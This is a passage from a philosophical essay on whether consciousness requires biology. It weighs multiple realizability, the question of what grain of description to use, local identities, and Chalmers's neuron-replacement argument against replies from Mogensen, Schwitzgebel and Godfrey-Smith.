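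Seth's positive case starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Some of these predictions concern the body's internal condition and help to keep it within the limits needed for survival, which may be why emotions feel good or bad. Seth argues that the same kind of regulation extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own material and maintain their boundaries. On this view, there is no level below which the process stops and only material remains. He acknowledges that the principle he uses to connect metabolism with perception is still much debated.

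The definition is neutral between Cao's reason and Block's. Seth describes one scenario in which consciousness depends on functions that perhaps only living systems can perform, and another in which it depends on intrinsic properties of the biological material. A functionalist could accept the first. Similarly, *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) holds that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism but leaves open the possibility of artificial consciousness.

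### From what the brain does to what the mind needs

Saad doubts that the usual claims about biology and consciousness identify the link that matters for whether a machine could be conscious. Suppose scientists found a neural state that occurred in humans exactly when they were conscious. That state would presumably have a function, so a functional state might match consciousness in humans equally well, and a machine might have that functional state too. Or a machine might be conscious because of some silicon state that no human can be in. Studying humans alone doesn't rule out either possibility.

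Saad therefore focuses on the "biological requirement", the thesis that under the actual laws of nature, having an experience requires having *some* biological state. He doesn't defend it, but he shows that fairly weak assumptions imply it. It follows from the claim that experiences are biological states, but also from the weaker claim that each experience has a biological state that is enough to produce it. It also follows from "tethering" views, on which experiences depend on functional states that happen to need a biological system to produce them. Cao's position is the obvious example, so her evidence could show that minds need biology without supporting the identity theory.

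Even the biological requirement follows from Cao's evidence only if the mind depends on the functions she describes. Caffeine's effects show that adenosine affects how alert people feel, but adenosine might do this only by changing how neurons fire. Saad quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that chemicals in the brain affect experience only through their influence on computation. If that is right, a device could replace adenosine with any signal that had the same influence on computation. To show that a mind needs adenosine itself, one has to show that its effects matter at the relevant grain and that nothing else could produce them.

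In an online discussion of *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, one participant concedes that the case for each mechanism is tenuous but argues that, with so many candidates, at least one probably matters. If twenty mechanisms each had an independent 10 percent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But the chances aren't independent, because if the mind is generally insensitive to small chemical differences, probably none of the twenty matters. And a mechanism that matters might still be replaceable. Another participant, with 23 years in computational neuroscience, replies that neurons seem to carry enough information to account for conscious experience. He expects even a rough simulation to produce something very like an average human experience.

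Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the patterns that matter in a nervous system to the spiral of a tornado, which persists while the air in it changes. On this view, living cells may be essential to what the brain does, but the finest description of them won't show the important patterns. Cao agrees that it would be useful to have middle-level descriptions that other materials could satisfy, but she doubts that any exist.

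### Dung's case for a coarser grain

Dung, in *Consciousness without biology*, argues that consciousness doesn't depend on fine biological detail. He imagines "psychological duplicates", silicon systems with bodies like ours that share our behavior and our coarse-grained functional organization, for example by using the same algorithms. He thinks anyone who lived among them would find their consciousness as obvious as other people's. He says that if we can predict that we would be justified in believing they are conscious after meeting them, we should believe it now.

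This first argument is fairly weak. The duplicates would convince us by their behavior, which we already know because Dung has stipulated it. Meeting them would make the belief harder to resist without giving us much new evidence for it.

Dung's second argument is better. Dung assumes that scientists should study consciousness by finding measures of it (such as verbal reports and the ability to tell stimuli apart), seeing which measures go together, and looking for a mechanism that explains why. If psychological duplicates existed, the same abilities would go together in them as in us, and the same coarse-grained mechanism would explain this in both. Identifying consciousness with that mechanism gives one simple explanation. Someone who identifies it with a biological process still needs the shared mechanism to explain what humans and duplicates have in common. Dung adds that a test for certain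 brain structures would not apply to the duplicates, just as a test for silicon parts would not apply to us.

Block could object that reports and discriminations measure what he calls access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, decision and speech. He distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like. He said on Mindscape that machines may have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Dung replies that if consciousness is separate from the mechanism behind all our measures of it, it is unclear how scientists could study it. That is a serious problem for Block's position, but it doesn't show that the position is false.

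The argument applies differently to Cao, who doesn't separate the mind from its functions. Dung cites her in conceding that computer hardware may be unable to duplicate the very fine-grained functions of neurons and brain chemistry. He claims only that it could duplicate the coarser functions, and that these are what matter for consciousness. His conclusion is conditional on such duplicates being possible, and Cao's doubts about reproducing a whole mental life give some reason to question that. But if they are possible, the facts about nitric oxide and ATP would show that our brains are hard to copy in full, but not that a mind requires a full copy.

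## Whether identity returns when mind and brain are described at the same grain

Dung's silicon duplicates match us at a coarse grain but differ from us at a fine one. Putnam's comparison of mammals and octopuses follows the same pattern. Bechtel and Mundale (1999) argue in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* that this pattern comes from the methodological error of describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. They hold that multiple realizability looks obvious only because philosophers make this error.

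The argument that people and octopuses share one mental state, hunger, with two different realizers uses a loose standard for hunger and a strict one for brains. It defines hunger as whatever state makes an animal look for food, so both animals have it, but it compares their brains in enough detail to find many differences. In a conference version of the paper, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) point out that the two animals seek different foods, in different ways and under different conditions, so their hungers also differ at a fine grain. They claim that if we describe the brains as loosely as we described hunger, we will count the brain activity as the same too. We may use either grain, as long as we use the same one for hunger and for brains.

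Bechtel and Mundale draw their evidence from how neuroscientists classify brains. Korbinian Brodmann's map of the human cortex, published in 1909, has 47 areas. He studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to corresponding areas in different species. Researchers still study vision in macaques to understand it in people. Brain-imaging studies usually average results over many subjects, and Bechtel and Mundale argue that averaging would leave no pattern if each brain worked differently.

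This is good evidence that mammals' brains are alike, but mammals inherited their brains from a common ancestor. The last ancestor we share with the octopus lived more than 500 million years ago, and Brodmann's map doesn't extend to octopus brains. Finding a function in the same place in every brain also doesn't show that the same mechanism performs it. The Brains Blog's *Brain lesions and multiple realization* makes this point about studies of brain damage.

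If Bechtel and Mundale are right, their argument threatens functionalism more than the original collapse argument did. The original argument required the finest grain, where no state occurs twice. If mind and brain are described at the same grain, an identity theorist could choose one at which pains recur, and a functionalist who chose the same grain would find that her kinds had the same instances as some neural kinds. This would be true at any grain they shared. But the two views would agree only about actual instances, since Bechtel and Mundale limit their claim to organic life forms. They also don't expect functionalism to fail, because neuroscientists can't mark out brain areas without asking what the areas do.

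### What counts as the same grain

Let *m* be the map that sorts the detailed states of all creatures into mental kinds, and *b* the map that sorts them into neural kinds. A mental kind has more than one neural realizer when *m*(*s*) = *m*(*s*′) but *b*(*s*) ≠ *b*(*s*′) for some states *s* and *s*′. A one-to-one match between mental and neural kinds would rule this out, and it requires *m* and *b* to group the states in exactly the same way.

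Two groupings can be equally coarse without coinciding. Sorting the states of the three-switch parity detector by majority vote gives two classes of four, and so does sorting them by the left-hand switch, but majority vote puts 000 and 100 together while the left-hand switch separates them. So if "the same grain" means "equally coarse", describing mind and brain at the same grain doesn't guarantee that their kinds match. If it means that the groupings coincide, a match is guaranteed only by definition, and we would still need to show that brains have neural kinds that coincide with mental ones.

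The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pressed this difficulty in the discussion below his post *What is "the grain problem"?*. Pete Mandik offered him two parallel series. The mental series was seeing, identifying objects by sight, and identifying them by color. The neural series was processing beyond the retina, processing in one of the cortex's visual pathways, and processing in V4, an area of that pathway. Aizawa replied that the neural series also has to include descriptions coarse enough to cover both people and octopuses, which have no V4.

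Another participant, Brandon Towl, suggested that a coarse brain state might be an abstract property of a network. For example, the neurons that control an arm movement can vary a lot in location and connections between individuals, while the statistics of their combined activity remain stable. An octopus could perhaps share such a property. But it is hard to see why only neurons could have it, and if other things can, the identity theorist has matched the mental state to a brain state by adopting a functional kind.

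Brains sometimes look more alike when we examine smaller parts, so species with different circuits can match at the level of molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Bickle's example of memory consolidation, the process that turns short-term memories into lasting ones. Flies, sea slugs and mice have very different nervous systems, yet the same chain of molecular signals contributes to consolidation in all three. Experimenters have altered a single protein in the chain to produce animals that keep their short-term memory but can't consolidate it. Sharing this chain doesn't make it identical to consolidation, though, since liver cells use much the same chain to regulate blood sugar.

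The psychological side may not even have a single scale to match. Rupert (2022) observes in *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration* that scientists regularly combine quantities from different scales in one model. For example, researchers who model the daily clock inside a neuron add equations for the influence of other neurons, and those who study pain look for correlations between the skin's electrical response and what people say.

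### When a difference in mechanism counts

An identity theorist can do without a general guarantee by arguing, case by case, that each proposed example of multiple realization fails. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, think philosophers rarely demand such scrutiny because they picture the mind as a program, and programs can run on different machines. They warn that a process can resemble a computation without being one. Digestion, for instance, has undigested food as its input and digested food as its output, but nobody concludes from this that the stomach is a computer.

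Shapiro had argued earlier that two corkscrews don't count as different realizations merely because one is steel and the other aluminum. Both are rigid enough to pull a cork, and that is all that matters about the metal. In their 2016 book on multiple realization, he and Polger give four conditions for a genuine case:

1. Two things belong to the same kind in one classification, such as psychology's.
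2. They belong to different kinds in another, such as neuroscience's.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that place them together in the first.
4. These differences don't merely correspond to differences between members of the shared kind, such as one doing the job better than the other.

The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) uses watches to explain why such conditions are needed. Two watches whose hands differ slightly in length are not two ways of realizing a watch, because the difference isn't relevant enough. A mechanical watch and a digital one are much better candidates, because they keep time in different ways, the first with a balance wheel and the second with a vibrating crystal.

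Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibers from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. In a study published in 2000, the researchers rewired one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light. When signals from a light could reach the cortex only by the rewired route, the ferrets still mostly treated it as a light, so it seems that auditory cortex can realize vision.

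The case meets condition 1 if we describe vision coarsely, but it is doubtful that it meets condition 2. The rewired cortex is in the usual place for hearing, yet its neurons formed the pinwheel-shaped arrangement of preferred angles typical of visual cortex. If we classify cortex by its circuits, the ferrets seem to have grown visual cortex in an unusual place. The location itself fails condition 3, because being nearer the ear doesn't help an animal see. The circuits still differed somewhat from normal ones, because the pinwheels were less orderly, but the ferrets' eyesight by this route was also less sharp. To the extent that the disorder explains the poorer sight, this difference fails condition 4.

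I think this verdict is right, but we can learn little from the case about more distant comparisons. Auditory and visual cortex are both six-layered mammalian cortex, so it isn't surprising that one can develop into something like the other.

Mark Couch, who defends Bechtel and Mundale, thinks the matter depends on whether the physical states are really of different types and whether the functions are really the same. His example is the octopus eye, which Putnam had likened to ours. Couch finds that the two eyes differ in their pigments, their retinas and the way they focus. These differences also make them respond to different stimuli and at different speeds, so they don't perform exactly the same function. Couch regards both questions as empirical, to be answered case by case.

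This is more careful than a general promise that a finer description of the mind will always reveal a difference to match the one in the brain. Someone who made that promise could split any mental kind whenever its realizers turned out to differ, and no discovery could prove her wrong. Also, if every difference in response speed makes a new kind of vision, we can no longer say that two people with slightly different reaction times both see.

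Shapiro argues for splitting kinds when the mechanisms differ a lot. If two realizers share many of their causally relevant properties, they aren't really distinct. If they share few, hardly any laws apply to both, and those that do are "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Electric fish are a plausible counterexample. Some African and South American fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field, and each shifts the frequency of its field when a neighbor's frequency is close enough to interfere. The two groups evolved this behavior independently, but they work out which way to shift by essentially the same method, comparing the timing and strength of signals across the body. Their brains make the timing comparison at different stages of processing, yet a single description of the method applies to both groups and is informative. Avoiding interference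 is much simpler than feeling pain, so the example supports multiple realization of a simple ability better than of a mental state like pain.

### Differences that cancel out

In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett object to Bechtel and Mundale's argument from scientific practice. As they reconstruct it, Bechtel and Mundale assume that neuroscience would not constrain psychology if mental properties had various neural realizers. Neuroscience plainly does constrain psychology, so mental properties must not have various realizers. Aizawa and Gillett reject the assumption because the powers of the realizers together determine the powers of what they realize. Knowledge of either therefore helps to rule out theories of the other, however many realizers there are. This objection to the argument seems decisive to me, but it does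 not address the charge of mismatched grains.

Aizawa and Gillett also claim that variation is common within a single species. In the primary visual cortex, the arrangement of cells that respond most strongly to particular angles differs from one macaque to another, and so does the size of the columns of cells that respond most strongly to one eye. Even in adult animals, a small percentage of the spines that carry synapses appear or disappear over months. But Aizawa and Gillett admit that researchers can't yet connect this variation with a particular psychological property, so it may be as irrelevant to psychology as the length of a watch's hands is to keeping time.

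Aizawa (2022) gives a more precise case in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*. He says that a property has multiple realizations when two different sets of lower-level properties, both at the same scientific level, each give something the powers that define that property. Men with normal color vision can have either of two versions of the red-cone pigment. The versions differ in a single amino acid and absorb light slightly differently. Polger and Shapiro object that accounts like this let the difference of a single molecule count as multiple realization. Aizawa replies that only some differences count. He ignores the pigments' difference in electrical polarity, for example, because polarity contributes nothing to color vision.

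Bechtel and Mundale could still say that "normal color vision" is too coarse. The two groups of men pass the same screening test, but their pigments absorb light differently, so they may not match colors in exactly the same way. Aizawa therefore adds the example of transducin, a protein that passes on the signal after a pigment has absorbed light. He argues that variation in transducin wouldn't affect which colors a person can tell apart. But he needs a variant that makes no difference even in a finer description of vision. Some mutations in the cones' transducin cause total color blindness, and a milder one might still change how quickly or strongly the cones respond, which could show up in such a description.

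Differences that compensate for each other avoid this problem. The resistance of a wire is *ρL*/*A*, where *ρ* is the resistivity of the metal, *L* the length and *A* the cross-sectional area. Doubling both the length and the area leaves the resistance unchanged. Aluminum has about 1.6 times the resistivity of copper, so an aluminum wire needs about 1.6 times the area of a copper wire of the same length to have the same resistance. Wires of different shapes and metals can therefore have the same resistance, however precisely we specify it.

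In the body, too, different physical conditions can produce the same result. The speed of a nerve impulse depends on the fiber's diameter and its electrical properties, so different combinations can give the same speed, much as different settings in a lobster's neural circuits can produce the same rhythm. As people age, the lens of the eye becomes more sharply curved, which ought to make them nearsighted, but changes in how its interior bends light roughly offset this. If some mental property works this way, describing it more finely won't give each realizer its own mental type, so matching the grains doesn't guarantee identity.

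We don't know whether pain works like this. Even if it does, the identity theorist could identify pain with some overall physical quantity that nervous systems with different parts can produce. Resistance, for example, is a physical property even though many combinations of length, area and metal produce it. Compensation would then rule out identifying pain with a particular set of neural details, but not with a coarser physical property.

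### One identity for each kind of creature

If no single physical property is common to all pains, the identity theorist can fall back on many local identities. Kim developed Lewis's idea that identities hold relative to a kind of creature by replacing the general law connecting mind and brain with a series of laws of this form:

In anything with structure *T*, mental state *M* occurs exactly when physical state *P* does.

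In humans, *P* might be a pattern of cortical activity, and in octopuses something quite different. Kim thinks that such local reductions are normal in science and enough for any reasonable purpose. Philosophers of science who agree often cite temperature, which is one thing in a gas, another in a solid, and a third in a vacuum. A vacuum contains no molecules but can still have a temperature because of the radiation in it.

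Kim expected the structures to be narrower than species, and they may have to be much narrower. After damage to the left hemisphere, the right hemisphere sometimes takes over language, so the law for one person might change during her life. Kim and Bickle point out that people usually perform worse after such a change, and that recovery follows similar patterns in different brains. So the new state may not have quite the same function as the old one. But it would be odd to deny that a patient understands language if she has recovered enough to understand what we say.

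The larger problem is Block's question to Lewis about why the human state and the octopus state both count as pain. A list of local laws gives the physical state for each creature but does not explain why the same mental term applies to all of them. Physicists can explain what makes different quantities temperatures because they define temperature in general by how much a system's entropy rises when it gains a little energy. The obvious candidate for a general account of pain is its causal role, but then the local identities depend on functionalism to determine which states count as pain.

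Kim answers that pain in general isn't a scientific kind. He holds that causal powers define such kinds, so if each pain has only its realizer's powers, pains whose realizers have different powers belong to different kinds, much as jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. This is consistent, but it gives up the question, because it implies that human pain and octopus pain don't share a nature that a theory of pain could describe. Kim gives functionalists who disagree no reason to change their minds except his principle about causal powers.

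### What the instances have in common

Hemmo and Shenker instead challenge the functionalist to say what the instances of a mental kind share. They start from a simplified world that classical mechanics describes completely. A microstate of this world gives the exact position and velocity of every particle, and there are no further facts. Two different microstates can still share a physical aspect. For example, two gases whose molecules move quite differently may have the same average kinetic energy. On their theory, every genuine kind, including every mental kind, is a physical aspect of this sort.

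If all pains share a physical aspect, then pain is that aspect and only the details around it vary, so the multiple realization was only apparent. If they share no physical aspect, then each pain must have something non-physical that makes it a pain. Hemmo and Shenker call this token dualism. It contradicts token physicalism, which most functionalists accept.

The functionalist's best answer is to ask what counts as a physical aspect. In the relay and transistor versions of the three-switch parity detector, a moving arm and a charge in a semiconductor share no familiar physical quantity that makes both devices register "odd". But the arrangement of particles in each device, together with the laws of nature, determines what it would do on receiving a 0 or a 1, so nothing non-physical has to be added for both to be in the "odd" state.

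If a physical aspect is *any* condition that the physics settles in this way, the functionalist can accept the first option. Pain is then a physical aspect that consists in how states would lead to other states, and nothing in the argument rules out silicon sharing it. This view differs from the brain-state theory that Putnam attacked. If only quantities like average energy count as physical aspects, the second option doesn't follow, because two states can share no such quantity and still be entirely physical.

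Hemmo and Shenker could object that this broad notion lets too many things count as physical aspects. Any list of microstates, however arbitrary, would define one, and a kind ought to be more than a list. The functionalist can answer that the members of her kind share a pattern of causal dependence, whether or not anyone chooses to group them. But the relay and transistor devices share more than one such pattern, since both are parity detectors and both are arrangements of three switches. She still has to choose a grain to say which pattern makes a state a pain.

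## Stopping where behaviour is fixed

A functionalist could stop adding detail once her description determines how a system would behave. Chalmers (1995) builds this standard into his principle of organizational invariance in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Under this principle, if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has experiences of exactly the same kind. A grain is fine enough if describing the system at that grain determines what it can do and is disposed to do. Chalmers uses neurons as his illustration and thinks they are probably a fine enough level for the brain, though he allows that a coarser level might also work.

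One specifies an organization, in his sense, by giving the number of components, the number of states each can be in, and the rules by which the components' next states and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. Anything can be a component. Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share an organization and are in corresponding states, so a twin who shares your organization is not your isomorph while he is asleep and you are awake.

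The rule is meant to avoid collapse by allowing that a silicon chip could, in principle, do a neuron's job. The chemistry of neurons would then matter only because it helps determine how they affect one another. It is also meant to avoid liberalism by requiring more than a loose resemblance. The two hemispheres of your brain probably realize a simple two-component organization that all sorts of things could share, but that organization doesn't determine how you would behave. At the neural grain, Blockhead isn't your isomorph either, since nothing in its workbook corresponds to your individual neurons. A crowd with one person for each neuron could be your isomorph, and Chalmers accepts that such a crowd would be conscious.

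The principle gives a sufficient condition for having an experience, but not a necessary one. No two people have the same neurons connected in the same way, so a functionalist who *defined* pain by your organization at the neural grain would have to deny that anyone else feels it. As Chalmers uses the principle, once two systems match closely enough to guarantee the same behaviour, no further difference between them affects what they feel.

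### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's best-known argument for the principle develops Pylyshyn's story about replacement chips, which Godfrey-Smith thinks may have been the first of its kind. Chalmers also cites versions by the philosophers Savitt and Cuda, including Cuda's 1985 paper *Against Neural Chauvinism*.

Suppose Robot is your functional isomorph, with a silicon chip in place of each of your neurons, but has no experiences. Surgeons could gradually turn you into a copy of Robot by replacing your neurons with chips. The first chip needs tiny devices to detect incoming electrical and chemical signals, and others to send the signals the neuron would have sent. Once the surgeons replace a neighboring neuron too, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. As the silicon region grows, chemistry remains only at its edges, and in the end it plays no essential role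 anywhere.

You have experiences at the start and, by assumption, none at the end. So they either vanish suddenly at some step or fade along the way.

If experiences vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron can eliminate a whole field of vivid experience, and switching repeatedly between the neuron and the chip would make it disappear and return. Chalmers objects that this would require a brute discontinuity unlike anything in the known laws of nature. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides answers with the example of a vase hanging from a rope. If you cut the rope one fiber at a time, at some point the vase falls and smashes. Chalmers can reply that even a falling vase passes through every height on the way, so the analogous loss of experience would still be a fading. But the fall takes only a moment, and a person whose experience faded that quickly would not be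 out of touch with it for long. Aides's example shows that a sudden loss is intelligible, though it would still be surprising if so much depended on one neuron.

If experience fades slowly, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences. You are at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Joe is at the same game, but he sees a tepid pink where you see red, and his headache is only a faint twinge. Since he is your isomorph, he exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about his head just as you do. On a functional account of judgment, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. So Joe is conscious, rational and paying attention, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experiences never faded and that Robot has them too.

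John Searle suggested that the patient might notice the loss and be unable to say so. The patient would want to cry out that he was going blind but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could be the new belief that he is going blind, or his horror at it. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle would hardly attribute the belief to the chips. Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but Chalmers thinks their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Experience also fades when we fall asleep, but then our judgments and abilities change with it.

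The argument, if it works, shows that experience depends on no finer detail than judgment does. Joe's situation is supposed to be absurd because he judges everything as you do while experiencing it differently. He can judge as you do only if the chips preserve whatever judgment depends on, and the argument doesn't establish how fine-grained that is.

Chalmers claims only that isomorphs have the same experiences under the actual laws of nature, and he notes that a property dualist could agree. The principle is also conditional. If Cao is right that silicon can't do what brain tissue does, no silicon isomorph is possible and the principle implies nothing about silicon. It could be true even if brains were the only things with the organization.

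### Experiences that change unnoticed

The fading argument doesn't show that Robot's experiences are the same as yours. Robot might see blue where you see red, and people in the middle of the series might see something in between without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences are. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument, the one Pelczar adapted for Blockhead. If we divide the series into ten equal stages, two neighboring stages must differ noticeably, because red can't turn into blue in ten steps that are each too small to notice. Chalmers imagines that surgeons take the silicon circuit responsible for that difference and install it in your head as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth would change how the apple in front of you looks from red to, say, blue and back, and you would never notice.

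Chalmers also concludes that function is the only principled place to draw the line between details that affect experience and details that don't. The molecules in your neurons are constantly moving and being exchanged while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such details as well as on organization, yours might be changing all the time without your noticing. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that we can notice large changes in our experience. Chalmers thinks that someone who says replacing neurons with silicon would change experience unnoticeably has given up that assumption.

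This is a good argument against the view that *every* molecular detail matters to experience. It is less effective against the view that experience requires neurons. On that view, swapping one water molecule for another makes no difference because the cell is still a neuron, whereas a chip is not. Defenders of this view need to explain why being a neuron matters, but they don't have to say that experience changes whenever molecules do.

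### Whether Joe definitely has experiences

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, proposes that for part of the series there may be no fact about whether experience is present, so it might neither vanish suddenly nor fade. Call the people in the series *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, and let *E* be the vivid experience of the game that *X*₁ has. It is true that *X*ᵢ has *E* when *i* is small, false when *i* is large, and neither true nor false in between. There is then no *i* for which it is true that *X*ᵢ has *E* and *X*ᵢ₊₁ doesn't, so experience doesn't vanish at any particular step. Nobody in the series definitely has a pale experience that he mistakes for a vivid one either. It is indeterminate whether Joe has *E*, and he definitely has no other experience.

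Mogensen explains why the series might be like this by supposing that consciousness is a certain organization *of neural tissue*, much as water is the liquid form of H₂O in particular. *E* would then be a pattern of activity across the whole brain. The chips preserve the pattern, but as their number grows, it becomes unclear whether the pattern is still one of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, though there is never a bronze of anybody else.

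Some philosophers think every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't discover. They would have to say that one particular neuron makes the difference. Mogensen argues that even this needn't be absurd. If you wrote "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing would get fainter, but it would describe equally bright socks until there was no sentence left on the page. Experience might likewise represent a bright uniform for as long as it represents anything.

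The order in which the surgeons work causes more trouble for Mogensen. Suppose they begin with all the neurons that carry visual information and leave the others alone. Someone who thinks experience requires neurons would presumably say that Joe has lost his visual experience and kept his headache. But then Joe is definitely conscious and definitely wrong about what he sees, which is the result Mogensen wanted to avoid. He answers by assuming what he calls neural holism, the view that the parts of a brain-wide pattern are conscious only as parts of such a pattern. Then either Joe still has the whole of *E*, or he has none of it, or it is indeterminate whether he has it.

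Holism would explain why a person's experiences at one time seem to belong to a single overall experience, and Chalmers himself accepts a form of it. But its consequences in this case are strange. The neurons involved in Joe's headache are intact and firing just as yours are, yet it may be indeterminate whether his head hurts, because of what his visual areas are made of. Mogensen says in the 2024 version of *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that he goes back and forth on whether he can believe this kind of holism, and he claims to have weakened Chalmers's argument without refuting it. That seems fair. His reply gives someone who already thinks neural tissue is essential a consistent, though not very comfortable, account of the series.

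### Whether to believe Joe

Eric Schwitzgebel's objection, in the blog post *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2022), requires no theory of vagueness. He argues that only people who suspect Robot has no experiences, even though it says it does, need persuading. These people don't trust what Robot says about itself, but Chalmers needs them to trust Joe, who says exactly the same things and already has many of the same chips.

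Schwitzgebel uses a simplified model of introspection to show why Joe might be wrong. Suppose the brain has an introspection module that sends queries to other regions and uses their responses to produce judgments about what the person is experiencing. Surgeons replace the region that normally hosts the feeling of thirst with chips. The chips are designed to send the module the same responses the neurons would have sent, so Joe concludes that he still feels thirsty, whether he does or not. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), a second post with the same title, compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns the red light green. Even a person with excellent eyesight would get the tree's color wrong.

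Saying that genuine introspection is never mistaken doesn't help Chalmers, because the skeptic will reply that Robot doesn't genuinely introspect and will wonder whether Joe does. We could extend our trust in ordinary people along the series toward Robot, or our distrust of Robot back toward ordinary people, and the story gives no reason to stop at any particular point in either direction.

Chalmers claimed that conscious, rational beings with nothing wrong with them are generally right about their experiences. But all our evidence for this comes from people whose brains consist entirely of neurons, and the dispute is over whether it holds for other brains. As Mogensen reports, Block likewise objects that Chalmers begs the question when he infers from Joe's organization that nothing is wrong with him.

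Some theories imply that people like Joe would exist. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that integrated information theory predicts that consciousness would gradually fade as simulated neurons took over, and describes a patient who advocates the theory. He would be in the uncomfortable but coherent position of still insisting that he was conscious while his own theory implied that his consciousness was fading.

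So the fading argument gives anyone who seriously doubted organizational invariance little reason to accept it. The principle could still be true, and Schwitzgebel himself favors a similar conclusion for a different reason. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) argues that if the universe contains many species that behave in sophisticated ways and differ greatly in what they are made of, it would be a suspicious coincidence if ours were one of the few with the right material for consciousness. This argument concerns behavior and materials, so it doesn't settle how much detail a functionalist should include.

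### A reason to look inside

Even if the principle is true, the behaviour rule doesn't pick out a stopping point. It requires a grain fine enough to determine behaviour, and a description of every molecule also meets that requirement. To get a stopping point, one would have to choose the coarsest grain that determines behaviour, and a description at that grain mentions only behaviour.

We can group the total states of any deterministic system by putting two states in the same class whenever every series of future inputs would produce the same outputs from both. This grouping is a proper functional organization because two states in the same class always lead, on the same input, to states that also share a class. If those later states could differ in output, the original states could too. No coarser grouping would determine behaviour, since it would put together two states that give different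 outputs for some series of inputs. For the three-switch parity detector, the classes are "odd" and "even". For a person, each class is a complete set of behavioural dispositions, and until its sheets run out, Blockhead can be in any class that a person could reach.

Chalmers describes what happens inside the system because he treats it as having many components. But his definition allows any number of components, including one, and he doesn't specify what happens inside each neuron. A chip can replace a neuron as long as it has the right inputs and outputs, so the chip might look up its responses in a table. If a table can replace one neuron, a larger table could replace two neighboring neurons, then a whole region, and finally the whole brain, as in Blockhead. At every step, any remaining neurons would receive the signals they would have received anyway, and the patient would talk as before.

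Chalmers could answer that the larger tables destroy the organization that judgment requires. Someone with tables for half his brain would then have lost some of his beliefs along with some of his experience, so he would not be a rational person with false beliefs about his experience. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what thinking requires, which the behaviour rule doesn't support. If belief depends only on the brain's inputs and outputs, as Pelczar holds, the argument also applies to Blockhead.

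Experiments may not supply the missing reason either. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) describes how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use it to predict a subject's experience from the workings of her brain, and compare the prediction with what they infer from her reports. If the subject is replaced by a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside, the inference stays the same, but the prediction of a theory based on internal workings may change and no longer match it. If experimenters' inferences are independent of the theory they are testing, most current theories are already refuted.

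*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) turns this into a dilemma for functionalist theories. Suppose we replace a program with the shortest one that computes the same function. If a theory's prediction changes, the theory conflicts with the reports, which have stayed the same. If no such replacement could ever change the prediction, then nothing about the original program mattered beyond the function it computes, and the theory is trivial.

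A functionalist who considers internal processes can avoid this problem by denying that the same reports are equally good evidence in both systems. If Blockhead has no mind, its saying "I'm in pain" is no evidence of pain. But she then needs a reason to think Blockhead has no mind, and its behaviour, including its reports, can't provide one.

### The grain of behavior

Behaviour can be described in more or less detail. If you lift your arm today and lift it a millimetre higher tomorrow, whether you have done the same thing depends on how finely the movement is described. This is why Godfrey-Smith rejects the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. In his view, systems are functionally similar to various degrees, and a replacement part will always differ from the original by a millisecond or a few ions.

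The problem with the behaviour rule is that it can't settle how fine the functional description should be until we have decided how finely to describe behaviour. If two systems behave the same way only when every movement has exactly the same timing and extent, then a description that determines behaviour must include almost everything that affects a neuron's timing, and the functionalist is close to the finest grain again. If giving the same answers to the same questions is enough, a much coarser description will do.

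In another 2025 post, *Types and Degrees of Turing Indistinguishability*, Schwitzgebel shows how arbitrary that decision can be. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A machine might fool ordinary judges for five minutes but not experts for an hour, and it might be more convincing about sports than about consciousness. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to think any one of these standards is the right one for consciousness.

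Godfrey-Smith thinks his point also undermines the replacement argument. As more chips are added, the small differences accumulate inside the patient and in his behaviour, so we have no reason to think his experience stays the same. It could change a little at first and then a lot.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers replies that a duplicate doesn't have to be exact. According to Godfrey-Smith, who quotes the reply, this is because neurons are noisy. Each time a neuron acts, it could produce any of a range of results. A chip that produces a result within that range does only what the neuron might have done, so it performs as well as the neuron can reliably perform.

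Godfrey-Smith responds that this argument considers only one operation at a time. Neurons also change through their own activity, so they don't respond to the same stimulus the same way twice, and the effects compound over time. In his view, the brain's noise is one more functional difference between living and artificial systems, and doesn't justify ignoring the others.

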